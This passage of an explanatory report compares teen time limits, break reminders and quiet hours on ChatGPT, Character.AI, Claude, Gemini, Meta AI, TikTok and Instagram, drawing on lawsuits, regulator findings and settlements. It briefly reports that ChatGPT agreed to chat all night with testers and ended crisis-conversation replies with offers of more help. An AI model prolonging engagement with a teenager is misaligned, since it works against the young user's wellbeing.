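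CHILD USA, a child-protection group, welcomed the controls as a meaningful shift but criticised them for requiring families to opt in. FOSI's founder, Stephen Balkam, described the changes to Consumer Reports as "a kind of retrofitting". Spark & Stitch Institute's *ChatGPT’s New Parental Controls* similarly cites the American Psychological Association's advice that companies should prioritise young people's safety early in development.

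This criticism is more persuasive for content filters than for bedtimes. OpenAI can decide for all teenagers that ChatGPT shouldn't take part in violent roleplay, but parents are better placed to choose quiet hours because OpenAI doesn't know when a particular 17-year-old gets home from work or has to get up.

Instead of starting with an empty schedule, quiet hours could include a standard night block that parents could move or remove. OpenAI already takes this approach with its filter for sensitive content, which is on by default and which some linked parents can turn off. Families who never open the settings would then have a limit. A default block would be harder to apply to teenagers without a linked parent. Many would probably remove it if they could, but if they couldn't, a 17-year-old finishing an essay at 11 p.m. would have nobody to ask to lift it.

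## Time limits and reminders on other chatbots

Time limits on other chatbots range from stricter than ChatGPT's to none at all. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, has imposed the strictest limits. In less than a year, it moved from a notice after an hour of use to a daily cap and then to a ban on open-ended chat for under-18s. Anthropic lets Claude's users set their own limits and click past them. On Google's and Meta's services, parents mostly control time on the device or in the app, not time with the chatbot.

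### Character.AI's notice, cap and ban

Character.AI announced its hourly notice in December 2024, almost eight months before ChatGPT had break reminders. The announcement came days after parents filed a second lawsuit against the company, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). The suit concerned a 17-year-old and an 11-year-old and alleged, among other things, that the chatbot had given instructions for self-harm.

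Character.AI's notice went to users of all ages. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* says it appeared after an hour of talking to a chatbot, while *Character.AI retrains chatbot for teen safety following lawsuits* says it appeared after an hour on the platform, which would include time spent looking for characters. Unlike ChatGPT's 2025 pop-up, it showed users how long they had been there. Users could also adjust the notice, though under-18s had less freedom to do so.

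In March 2025 Character.AI added a weekly report for parents. It showed a child's average daily time, the characters they talked to most and the time spent with each, according to THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). But the report was optional and the teenager controlled whether it was on, so parents of a child who wanted to hide heavy use would probably not have received it. OpenAI gives parents nothing comparable for ChatGPT.

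On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it would limit their chats to two hours a day and lower that limit over the following weeks, according to the company statement printed by Fortune (2025). This was a true daily cap that required no action from parents.

A two-hour daily cap would affect few teenagers on ChatGPT, since they average less than 15 minutes a day by OpenAI's count. Character.AI's cap also lasted less than four weeks, with the ban approaching, so it could hardly have shown whether caps change habits. A teenager who chatted less in mid-November might have reached the limit or already moved to another service.

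Character.AI explained the decision in a press release quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025). It said journalists and regulators had asked what teenagers might encounter in AI chats and how open-ended chat might affect them "even when content controls work perfectly". The second concern helps explain why the cap was only temporary. If open-ended chat is itself the problem, a cap only reduces teenagers' exposure to it. The quoted explanation doesn't mention the lawsuits, but Fortune connected the ban to several that accused the company of endangering children.

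OpenAI, by contrast, kept teenagers on ChatGPT and added reminders. Character.AI sells conversation with characters, while many teenagers use ChatGPT for homework. But the difference is smaller in practice, because ChatGPT also agreed to talk all night when the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers asked.

### What replaced chat, and who still has it

Character.AI began phasing out chat for minors on 24 November 2025, starting in the United States. It offered them Stories instead, a visual format in which users choose how the characters and plot develop. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* presents this as an effort to keep teenagers on the site. The company had also promised videos and streams with characters. The October cap applied only to chat, so it wouldn't have stopped a teenager from spending three hours on these other features.

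eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists a two-hour daily limit for teenagers on Character.AI alongside the ban on chat. The limit is probably left over from the transition, since the company had announced it for chat and minors no longer have chat.

The ban affects only users whom Character.AI identifies as minors. The company announced a new age-checking system with the ban, but it is unclear how well it works. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warns that Character.AI doesn't verify ages and that users can easily enter a false birth date. But its guide describes the company as still working on the ban, so the warning may predate the new checks.

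In October 2026 a coalition of US state attorneys general told a bankruptcy court that users could get around the ban, that it didn't cover Stories and that a buyer could reverse it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states were seeking conditions on the company's sale, so they had reason to stress the ban's weaknesses. Bot Mutiny's account of their filing doesn't estimate how many teenagers had evaded the ban.

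Citing a lawsuit by Kentucky, the states said that people in the United States had created more than 21.6 million accounts by 13 March 2025, and that more than 2.1 million of these had a declared age under 18. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) describes these as 2.1 million accounts that belong to minors, although the figure is based on declared ages. The count ends more than seven months before Character.AI announced the ban, so it can't show how many teenagers left or stayed.

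The states consider it likely that Character.AI misclassified a significant amount of minors' data as adult data. A 15-year-old who had signed up with an adult's birth date in 2024 would have avoided both the cap and the ban without doing anything more, unless the new checks caught them. SiliconANGLE expected the ban to drive away about 10% of the service's 20 million users, but that assumes teenagers would leave rather than change their stated age or stay for Stories.

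The ban's future now depends on the sale of Character.AI's platform. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 but kept the service running, according to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). On 2 December it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder. Dupré identifies the investment firm Octave Advisors as the bidder's backer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), chief executive Colin Adams said the new owner was committed to the company's safety standards.

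The states want firmer conditions for a buyer than that assurance, including restrictions on open-ended chat for minors and age checks that don't rely only on the birth date a user enters. State regulators still oppose the deal ahead of a December court hearing, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

### Claude's limits are for the user to set

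Anthropic already required Claude's users to be adults when Character.AI restricted chat to adults, although ParentsTogether, a campaign group, called Character.AI the first major chatbot platform to do so. Claude's time tools therefore aren't protections for teenagers, but they are useful to compare with OpenAI's because they have the same names and work differently.

Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* describes two Claude tools that were in beta in July 2026 on the free plan and two paid plans. Users have to set up both tools themselves. For a break reminder, the user picks an amount of daily time from a menu, and when they reach it, Claude shows a message that they can snooze or dismiss. For quiet hours, the user picks days of the week and start and end times. If they open Claude during those hours, they see a reminder that they had set the time aside, and can choose "Continue".

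Quiet hours lock the user out of ChatGPT, but in Claude they only show a prompt that the user can click past. A parent who knows the term from one chatbot may therefore misunderstand what it does in the other.

Each design suits the person who sets the hours. An adult who planned to stop at 10 p.m. may have a good reason to continue at 11 and does not need anyone else's approval. A parent's limit would only be advice if a teenager could override it with one click. The weakness of Claude's approach is that it leaves the decision at 11 p.m. to the tired person the limit was supposed to restrain.

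Claude's break reminder also counts time differently, by adding up the user's sessions over the day. Short sessions spread over a day may never trigger a ChatGPT reminder, but they would trigger one on Claude once they reached the daily total the user had chosen. Unlike a daily cap, Claude's reminder lets the user carry on.

A tool like this could suit a teenager who wants a limit but doesn't want to link a parent's account, which ChatGPT's quiet hours seem to require.

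### What parents can do on Gemini and Meta AI

In July 2026 Google required parents to turn on its Gemini chatbot in Family Link, its parental-control app, before a child under 13 could use the chatbot with a supervised account. The age varies by country, and Google didn't offer Gemini on supervised accounts in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Parents could turn Gemini off again at any time. Google's instructions for managing Gemini listed no time limit or quiet hours for the chatbot itself.

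Parents can use Family Link to limit time on the whole device instead, but this doesn't control how much of that time a child spends with Gemini. Google's *Get started with Family Link* explains that the daily limit applies separately to each Android device or Chromebook, so a child with a two-hour limit and both a phone and a Chromebook gets four hours in total.

Parents can also exempt individual apps from the daily limit. According to Google's instructions for managing apps, exempt apps stay available after the time runs out, and parents can also allow them during hours when the device is scheduled to be off limits. If a parent exempted Gemini because it helps with homework, the daily limit would not apply to any use of Gemini.

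Google's Gemini page covers children under 13, who are too young for ChatGPT, so the switch and default it describes may not apply to a 15-year-old.

Meta offers a general assistant, Meta AI, and AI characters with their own personalities. In October 2025 it announced that parents would be able to block individual characters or turn off one-on-one character chats. But on 23 January 2026 it added a notice that it would pause teenagers' access to the characters worldwide while it built a new version. The pause also covered users who said they were adults but whom Meta suspected were teenagers, according to Mosseri and Wang's *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025). Meta still limited under-18s to the assistant in June 2026, according to its *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*.

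Meta, like Character.AI, removed character chat for minors instead of limiting time on it, although it described the pause as temporary. Teenagers can still use Meta AI, and parents can limit time on it only by limiting time on the whole app. Mosseri and Wang say the lowest daily limit for the app is 15 minutes, including time spent talking to AI. A parent can't use this setting to allow an hour of messages with friends but only ten minutes of Meta AI.

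Parents who supervise a teenager's account can see how much time the teenager spends on Instagram, Facebook or Messenger, and schedule breaks. They can also see up to ten general topics the teenager raised with Meta AI in the past week, but not the messages. Parents learn more from this than from ChatGPT's parental controls, though the time shown covers the whole app, not only Meta AI. Some of these settings may have changed since June, because Meta agreed in August to broad new protections for minors, as Wilkins reported in *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* (2026).

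### How the tools compare with ChatGPT's

| Tool | Who sets it | What it counts | Can the user pass it? | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT break reminders | OpenAI | Reportedly 90 active minutes within three hours | Yes | On |
| ChatGPT quiet hours | Linked parent | Time of day | No, apart from workarounds | Off |
| Character.AI hourly notice (2024) | Character.AI, with some user control | One hour of use | Yes | On |
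| Character.AI daily cap (autumn 2025) | Character.AI | Chat time per day, at first two hours | No, as announced | On for known minors |
| Claude break reminder | User | Minutes per day | Yes | Off |
| Claude quiet hours | User | Time of day | Yes | Off |
| Gemini switch for under-13s | Parent | Nothing | No | Gemini off until a parent allows it |
| Meta app limit | Supervising parent | Minutes per day in the app, including AI chats | Not specified in Meta's AI guidance | Parent has to set it |

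The defaults matter most in a family that never opens these settings. A 15-year-old who gives their real age gets break reminders on ChatGPT, no open-ended chat on Character.AI and no access to Claude. On Meta's apps, under the June rules, they can use the assistant but not the characters, and no parent has limited their time. If the same teenager claims to be 19 and the companies' age checks don't catch it, Character.AI's ban, Claude's age rule and Meta's pause on characters won't stop them. ChatGPT would still show the ordinary break reminders.

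## TikTok's 60-minute limit

TikTok has had a 60-minute daily limit for teenagers since 2023. In the company's own testing, some results of which came out through a lawsuit, teenagers' average use fell by about a minute and a half a day. Character.AI's daily cap didn't last long enough to show whether caps change habits.

### What happens after an hour

*New features for teens and families on TikTok* (Keenan, 2023) announced on 1 March that TikTok would soon put a 60-minute daily limit on every account belonging to a user under 18. Teenagers who reached the limit would have to enter a passcode to keep watching. Keenan, TikTok's head of trust and safety, wrote that this forced them to make "an active decision to extend that time". TikTok had consulted current research and specialists at Boston Children's Hospital, but Keenan acknowledged that experts don't agree on how much screen time is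 too much.

A teenager without a linked parent manages the time limit alone, which makes the passcode less of an obstacle. According to TikTok's help page *Screen time* in July 2023, users who reached the limit could close the app or enter a "preset passcode" to return. They could also choose a different limit or turn the setting off at any time. For these teenagers, the default daily cap therefore works much like a break reminder that requires a passcode.

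Teenagers who opted out and then spent more than 100 minutes on TikTok in a day got a prompt to set their own limit. Keenan reported that a similar prompt had increased use of the company's screen-time tools by 234% in tests, but gave no starting level. If 1% of teenagers had used the tools before, the increase would bring the share to about 3.3%. The figure also doesn't show whether anyone spent less time on TikTok.

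Children under 13 have the same 60-minute limit, but a parent or guardian has to enter a passcode to extend it, as GBH's *TikTok sets a new default screen time limit for teen users* (2023) reported. The passcode allows only 30 more minutes, according to SWGfL's *TikTok Announces New Screentime and Digital Wellbeing Tools*.

### Limits that parents control

Parents can get similar control through Family Pairing, which links their TikTok account to their teenager's. The March 2023 update let them choose a different daily cap for each day of the week. The caps initially ranged from 40 minutes to two hours, according to OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024). By March 2025, TikTok (2025) was giving a 30-minute weekday cap as an example.

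A teenager who reaches a cap set by a parent needs a passcode from the parent to continue. Common Sense Media describes it as a one-time code for that day, so the teenager can't reuse it the next day. Parents can also schedule "time away" from the app, which is TikTok's nearest equivalent to ChatGPT's quiet hours.

Family Pairing also shows parents how long their teenager spends on TikTok, how often they open it, and how much they use it during the day and at night. A parent who sees that most of the use happens after bedtime can change the schedule. ChatGPT's parental controls have neither a daily cap nor a report like this. All of these controls require linked accounts, and few families link them (see the section on how many families use parental controls).

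### Prompts at night

TikTok's 2023 update also let users schedule a pop-up sleep reminder. Two years later the company added a night prompt that teenagers didn't have to set up. If someone under 16 is using TikTok after 10 p.m., a full-screen message with calming music interrupts the feed. Those who stay get a second full-screen prompt that is harder to dismiss, according to Fortune.

TikTok said that in countries where it had tested the feature, the vast majority of teenagers kept it switched on. This is weak evidence that the feature helps them sleep. A teenager may leave a reminder on because it works, or because dismissing it takes less effort than finding the setting to turn it off.

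By October 2025, a TikTok guide for parents (2025) listed guided meditation and muted notifications under "Sleep Hours", along with optional break reminders after a period of uninterrupted use. Push notifications stopped at 9 p.m. for ages 13 to 15 and at 10 p.m. for ages 16 and 17. Internet Matters, which publishes online-safety guides for parents, suggests setting the break reminders to fit the daily limit, for example every ten minutes for a child with a 40-minute limit.

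The 60-minute default still applied automatically to users aged 13 to 17 in February 2026, according to Euronews' *TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law, Commission says* (2026).

### The test in Kentucky's lawsuit

A lawsuit by the state of Kentucky made details of internal TikTok documents public in October 2024. In an experiment with the time-limit prompts, teenagers' average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. OPB gave nearly identical figures, as did a reporter interviewed by Louisville Public Media (2024). All three relied on Kentucky's complaint, so their agreement confirms what the state alleged but isn't independent evidence that the result was right.

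The drop of 1.5 minutes is about 1.4% of the original average. The table compares this drop with two other outcomes, assuming the prompts in the test appeared after 60 minutes, which is the default.

| Outcome | Average minutes a day | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prompts | 108.5 | None |
| With the prompts | 107 | 1.5 minutes, or 1.4% |
| A reduction of 10% | About 97.7 | 10.9 minutes, or 10% |
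| Every teenager stops at 60 minutes | 60 at most | At least 48.5 minutes, or 45% |

The prompts produced at most about 3% of the reduction in use that would have occurred if every teenager had stopped at the limit. With the prompts, teenagers still averaged 47 minutes over the limit.

The news reports don't give the number of teenagers in TikTok's test, its length or a margin of error. Louisville Public Media and ABC News call it an experiment, which may mean that TikTok compared teenagers who got the prompts with a group that didn't. OPB describes use "beforehand" and with the tool, which sounds more like a comparison of the same teenagers over time. In that case, a school holiday that started during the test could have hidden a larger effect, and one that ended during it could have caused the whole drop.

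The average also doesn't show how individual teenagers responded. The same 1.5-minute drop could have come from everyone stopping slightly earlier, or from 3% of teenagers cutting their use by 50 minutes a day while the rest changed nothing. In the second case, the prompts would have been valuable to that 3%. The average may also include many teenagers who never reached the limit and so never saw a prompt. If only half reached it, the drop among them would be about three minutes, which is still small.

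### How TikTok judged the tool

Kentucky also used the documents to argue that TikTok never wanted the limit to reduce use by much. According to the complaint, the company measured success in three ways, none of which was less screen time. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". Kentucky alleged that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the feature cut teenagers' use by more than 10%.

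A cut of just over 10% would still have left the average teenager on TikTok for more than an hour and a half a day, well above the limit the company was advertising to parents. The drop in the test was about a seventh of that size. Kentucky says TikTok then did not try to make the tool more effective.

TikTok replied that the lawsuit quoted its documents selectively. That could matter for the 10% threshold, because companies often set such thresholds to catch unexpected effects of a change, and the surrounding pages might show that TikTok did so here. The reply is less convincing as a defence of the test result, because the two averages don't depend much on context. TikTok could respond to them by publishing the full test.

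No state has yet put such claims against TikTok before a jury. Alabama was about to be the first, but it settled in September 2026. Reuters' *TikTok settles with Alabama ahead of first state trial* (2026) described the agreement as the company's first with a state and reported that TikTok was still fighting similar claims elsewhere.

### The European Commission's findings

The European Commission reached a similar view of TikTok's time limits in its own investigation. On 6 February 2026, it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive and breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the Commission described the time-management tools as "easy to dismiss" and said they introduced "limited friction". Euronews reported that this criticism covered the one-hour default for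 teenagers.

The Commission also doubted that parental controls were effective, because parents need time and skill to set them up. It accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. TikTok's dashboard for parents shows both, so the company evidently collects this information.

The Commission drew on TikTok's internal data, published research and interviews with specialists, including experts in behavioural addiction. Its announcement doesn't report how many teenagers dismiss the 60-minute prompt or how much longer they stay, so the Kentucky figures are still more informative about the size of the effect. The Commission's investigation is a second assessment by a body that saw internal material.

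The Commission wants changes to the feed as well as better tools. Its examples include disabling infinite scroll "over time", changing the recommendation system and introducing effective screen-time breaks, including at night. TikTok had announced its 10 p.m. prompt for under-16s almost a year earlier, so the Commission presumably considers that prompt too weak.

TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). It can examine the Commission's files and reply in writing before any decision. If the Commission confirms its view, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of annual turnover. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) bases the cap on TikTok's turnover, estimated at more than €30 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about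 €1.8 billion. Stokel-Walker bases it on the turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped to reach as much as $186 billion, so the maximum could be about $11 billion.

In July 2026 the Commission issued further preliminary findings against TikTok, on the privacy of minors' accounts. *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book* (McNeil, 2026) reports those findings and cites a Commission estimate that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on the app, at least four times the default limit. In November the Commission added preliminary findings on "rabbit holes", in which the feed shows users more and more material that can harm their mental health. TikTok called statements in those findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026). That article, dated 16 November,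 mentions the earlier findings on addictive design but no final decision on them, and none appears to have followed by early December.

### Alabama's two-hour limit

The Alabama settlement requires TikTok to introduce stricter limits before a court has decided whether the old ones worked. TikTok agreed to a two-hour daily limit for teenagers in the state and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., according to ABC News' *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (2026). It will also interrupt teenagers after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use. Everett reported in *AG Steve Marshall claims third Big Tech scalp of 2026* (2026) that parents will be able to lower the two-hour limit.

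Two hours is twice the existing default and more than the average teenager spent on TikTok in the test Kentucky described. Someone who used the app for 107 minutes every day would never reach the new limit. If it actually stops the heaviest users, it could still do more for them than a 60-minute limit they can lift themselves. Neither ABC News nor Everett reports whether teenagers will be able to continue with a passcode, whether the 60-minute default will remain or when the changes take effect.

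The two accounts also differ on the feed. ABC News reports that teenagers will have the option of a feed that isn't personalised, while Everett writes that they will get one by default. A default would change what most teenagers see, but an option may change little, since anyone who enjoys the personalised feed has no reason to switch.

Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, considers TikTok's promises "pretty weak" compared with those in a settlement Meta reached a month earlier. Everett thinks the two settlements' terms match almost line for line. Keller also notes that some of the wording is identical, so the two may disagree mainly about how much the remaining differences matter. Alabama will receive another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with TikTok, which gives it a financial reason to encourage them to settle.

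### A feed and a conversation

TikTok's results can't be applied directly to ChatGPT, because TikTok supplies the next video without a request, while ChatGPT ordinarily shows nothing more after a reply until the user writes again. The Commission argues that a steady supply of new content puts users into "autopilot mode" and weakens their self-control.

A TikTok prompt creates a stopping point in a feed that otherwise has none, while a ChatGPT conversation has a possible stopping point after every reply. This could make ChatGPT's break reminders less necessary. It could also make them less effective, since a teenager who has just typed a question may dismiss the reminder to get the answer.

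The contrast is weaker when ChatGPT ends a reply by offering more help, as it often did in the Youth AI Safety Institute's crisis conversations. A teenager still has to answer, but accepting an offer is easier than thinking of a new question. The closest equivalent to switching off infinite scroll would be for ChatGPT to stop ending replies with these offers once a session gets long.

Daily use is also higher on TikTok, where teenagers in the Kentucky test averaged well over an hour and a half, while OpenAI reports an average of under 15 minutes for ChatGPT. Most teenagers on ChatGPT would never reach a 60-minute cap, and a 1.4% reduction in 15 minutes would be about 13 seconds. TikTok's average also doesn't measure how the heaviest users respond, and they are the most likely to see ChatGPT's break reminders.

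TikTok tested how its limit affected daily minutes of use, whereas OpenAI's figure on break reminders describes only the five minutes after each reminder. The section on experiments covers independent researchers' findings on similar prompts.

The Kentucky result also has little bearing on quiet hours, because TikTok was testing a prompt that many teenagers could get past by themselves. A Family Pairing cap with a parent's passcode would be a better comparison, but the published details of the Kentucky case don't include a test of one.

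## Reminders and night limits on Instagram and YouTube

Instagram shows teenagers a reminder to leave after 60 minutes a day, while TikTok requires a passcode after the same amount of time. Teenagers can keep using Instagram unless a parent has set a limit that locks the app. That is due to change, because Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, agreed in August 2026 to cut teenagers off after two hours a day. YouTube also relies mainly on reminders, though parents can set a firmer limit on its feed of short videos.

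### What Teen Accounts turn on

Instagram began moving users under 18 into Teen Accounts in September 2024, starting with new sign-ups. Meta's *Introducing Instagram Teen Accounts* (2024) lists two automatic time settings, the 60-minute reminder and sleep mode. Sleep mode mutes notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and sends automatic replies to direct messages. By June 2025, Teen Accounts had reached every country where Instagram is available.

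Teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to make any of these settings less strict. To ask for it, they first have to set up parental supervision, which connects the parent's account to theirs. Teenagers aged 16 and 17 can change the settings themselves unless a parent already supervises the account. Teenagers don't need a parent's approval to use the app itself, according to Instagram's FAQ.

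A 14-year-old without a supervising parent can't turn off Instagram's 60-minute reminder but can ignore it every evening. The reminder is harder to remove than TikTok's limit, though getting past TikTok's passcode takes more effort than ignoring the reminder.

Supervising parents have two stronger tools. They can limit total daily use, after which the teenager can no longer open Instagram, and they can block the app at night or at other times they choose. However, few families use supervision.

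All of this assumes that Instagram knows the user is a teenager. At launch, Meta required teenagers to verify their age if they tried to use an account with an adult birthday. It dropped that requirement in March 2025, saying that it hadn't worked as well as hoped and had locked out some parents who shared devices with their children. Meta turned instead to technology that identifies likely teenagers and moves them into Teen Accounts, whatever birthday they gave.

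### Muted notifications and a locked app

Unlike quiet hours, Instagram's sleep mode doesn't lock the app, so a teenager can scroll as usual at 1 a.m.

| Instagram tool | Who turns it on | What happens | Can the teenager keep scrolling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute reminder | Meta | A notification suggests leaving | Yes |
| Sleep mode | Meta | Notifications go quiet from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | Yes |
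| Daily limit | Supervising parent | Access ends for the day | No |
| Blocked hours | Supervising parent | Access ends until the block is over | No |

Muting can still reduce use. An internal Meta presentation from May 2020, which came out in a lawsuit by New Mexico, has a graphic with arrows running from fewer notifications to fewer sessions to less time spent. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites the graphic as evidence that Meta understood the connection. The graphic doesn't show the size of the effect, so parents can't use it to estimate how many minutes sleep mode might save.

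A second presentation, from August 2022, covered late-night use. Meta found that 7.4% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week did so at times that were probably displacing sleep. Some of them may have picked up the phone because of a notification, and sleep mode should help them. Others may have been scrolling since 9 p.m., and muting notifications does very little for them because they're already in the app. The court's summary doesn't include the size of each group.

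### Why keeping the settings is weak evidence

Meta reported in April 2025 that 97% of teenagers aged 13 to 15 had kept the built-in restrictions. This is weak evidence that they approve of the restrictions, because teenagers of that age can't loosen them without a parent. One who finds the reminder irritating has to bring a parent into the app, set up supervision and ask for the change, and many would rather swipe the reminder away. The share of 16- and 17-year-olds who keep the settings would be more informative, since they can usually change them alone, but Meta's figure doesn't include them.

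As with TikTok's night prompt, teenagers can leave the reminder on and ignore it. A teenager who gets the message after 60 minutes on Instagram in a day and stays for another 40 counts towards the 97% just as much as one who leaves at once. The figure would be the same even if every teenager ignored the reminder and it saved no time.

The figure does show that a default reaches far more teenagers than an option. Instagram previously promoted a reminder called "Take a Break", which nudged young users to close the app. State attorneys general accused Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, of advertising it publicly when very few teenagers used it, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). The case settled, so no court ruled on the accusation. If it was true, making the reminder automatic got it to many more teenagers, but that doesn't show whether they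 stop using the app when they see it.

### The outside test of Instagram's safety tools

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, tested whether the tools worked as Meta described them. He ran the company's Protect and Care team from 2009 to 2015, was a consultant on wellbeing at Instagram from 2019 to 2021, and later testified for New Mexico. For *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), he and the university research group Cybersecurity for Democracy, along with several child-safety organisations, tested 47 safety tools. They rated 30 ineffective or no longer available and found that only eight worked without limitations.

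Press reports often repeated the overall failure rate, but it is weak evidence about time limits because most of the 47 tools dealt with harmful content or unwanted contact. Reuters reported that night-time muting of notifications and parental approval for settings changes both worked as advertised. These are two of the main parts of Instagram's approach to limiting teenagers' time. But teenagers can still use the app while notifications are muted, and the testers checked whether the tools worked without measuring how long real teenagers stayed on the app.

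Meta called the report misleading and said that teenagers in Teen Accounts saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. The last claim is much more relevant than the 97% figure because it is about what teenagers do. But Meta gave no number and didn't explain what it had compared, so the drop could have been one minute a night or 20.

### Project MYST and parental supervision

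Research by Meta and the University of Chicago also raises doubts about parental supervision. The study, called Project MYST (Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends), became public in February 2026 at a trial in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, a young woman known in court as Kaley, accused social media companies of creating addictive products that had harmed her.

For an internal Meta study, researchers surveyed 1,000 teenagers and their parents, according to ContentGrip's *Meta’s internal study suggests parental controls don’t curb teen social media overuse*. They found little connection between parents' actions, including setting time limits and restricting access, and teenagers' control over their own social media use. Teenagers who had been through stressful events reported less control, according to both ContentGrip and ProPakistani's *Research Shows Parental Control Does Not Help Social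 Media Addicted Kids* (2026).

Both headlines overstate what a survey can show. ContentGrip writes that supervision had "no measurable effect" on compulsive use, but the researchers compared existing families without assigning time limits to some and not others. Parents often set limits because a child is already struggling to stop, which can hide a real benefit of the limits.

Suppose researchers score difficulty in stopping from 0 to 10. Without limits, the children of strict parents would average 6 and other children 5. If the strict parents set limits that lower their children's scores by one point, both groups average 5. A survey would then find no difference between the groups, even though the limits helped. The bias can also make limits look better than they are, since parents who set them may have calmer households or more time.

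Meta's lawyers said in court that the study measured whether teenagers felt they used social media too much, not whether they were addicted. That's a fair distinction, and it makes "compulsive use" a loose description of the result. But the result still counts against the parental tools, because a time limit ought to relieve the feeling of using an app too much. A survey of what teenagers feel also can't show how many minutes they spent. A teenager whose parents cut Instagram from three hours to one might feel no more in control than before and still have gained two hours.

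Project MYST gives reason to doubt that supervision teaches teenagers to manage their own use. It is much weaker evidence about whether a cap that locks an app reduces time spent in it while the cap is on, because accounts of the trial don't separate families who used Instagram's own controls from those who took the phone away at dinner.

### New Mexico's monthly limit

On 6 August 2026 Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to limit how long teenagers in New Mexico can use its apps. He had found that Facebook and Instagram contributed to a youth mental health crisis and were a public nuisance, a legal category that also covers polluting factories. Meta's expert witnesses had argued that research doesn't prove that social media causes such harm, but the judge considered their view of the evidence too narrow.

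The order restricts users under 18 to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram combined. The state had asked for this limit before the second phase of the trial, as KVIA reported in *$375 Million landmark verdict against Meta* (2026). The judgment doesn't explain the choice of 90 hours.

The 90-hour monthly limit averages three hours a day over a 30-day month, but a teenager could use it all in the first ten days by spending nine hours a day on Instagram. The limit also wouldn't stop a teenager from scrolling until 4 a.m. on a school night, as long as hours remained.

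The monthly limit would affect only very heavy users. An expert said at trial that, according to Meta's data, the top 1% of teenagers in New Mexico spent 290 minutes or more a day on Facebook alone. A teenager who spent 290 minutes every day would reach the limit on the 19th day of the month, while one who averaged two and a half hours a day would not reach it at all.

The order also bans push notifications to under-18s from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days. Instagram already mutes notifications overnight by default, so the order mainly adds the school-day ban and extends the overnight ban to Facebook and to 16- and 17-year-olds who have turned sleep mode off. Meta may still deliver urgent alerts, as well as messages from people the teenager is connected to, so the ban may not help a teenager kept awake by a group chat.

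The order also requires Meta to keep its Teen Account features for users in New Mexico, and Meta can't weaken the required protections unless the state or the court agrees. Meta must also show new teenage users an information screen every day for their first 30 days. The screen may cover topics such as nudges and limits that users set for themselves.

Judge Biedscheid refused to restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendations, even though the judgment describes the first two as making the apps very difficult to stop using. The judge thought such an order could conflict with free-speech law and with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. It would also have put Meta at a disadvantage against competitors that weren't in the case. Teenagers in New Mexico will therefore keep all three features, with a limit on the hours they can spend in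 the feed.

In rejecting stricter age checks, Judge Biedscheid predicted that barriers on Meta's apps alone would send users to other platforms. The time limit raises the same concern, because a teenager who runs out of hours on Instagram can open TikTok or YouTube. Total screen time may therefore fall by much less than the order suggests.

It is doubtful that any teenager has encountered the limit yet. Two days after the ruling, Huamani and Schuettler (2026) reported in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that Meta had no deadline for introducing the measures and had said it would appeal. The measures are to last five years from the date of the judgment, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond, a financial guarantee. The limit is part of a final court order, but the August reports came too early to establish whether an appeal and a bond have since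 put it on hold.

Meta would also have to work out which users are in New Mexico. A law professor quoted in PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* suggested using the internet address a person connects from, which "works reasonably well enough". Software that disguises a user's location would probably get around this, much as changing a phone's time zone got around ChatGPT's quiet hours.

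### Two hours a day under the states' settlement

Less than three weeks after the New Mexico ruling, Meta accepted a stricter limit in a settlement with a large coalition of state attorneys general. The settlement will generally limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and block their access between midnight and 6 a.m., according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta also agreed to introduce automatic pauses during use and limit notifications at night and during school.

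Instagram had left these tools to supervising parents, but they will now apply without a parent doing anything. The two-hour limit is a default, and ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that the settlement restricts who can lift it. This restriction matters because many teenagers could get past TikTok's default limit by themselves.

| | New Mexico order | States' settlement |
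|---|---|---|
| Limit on use | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day by default |
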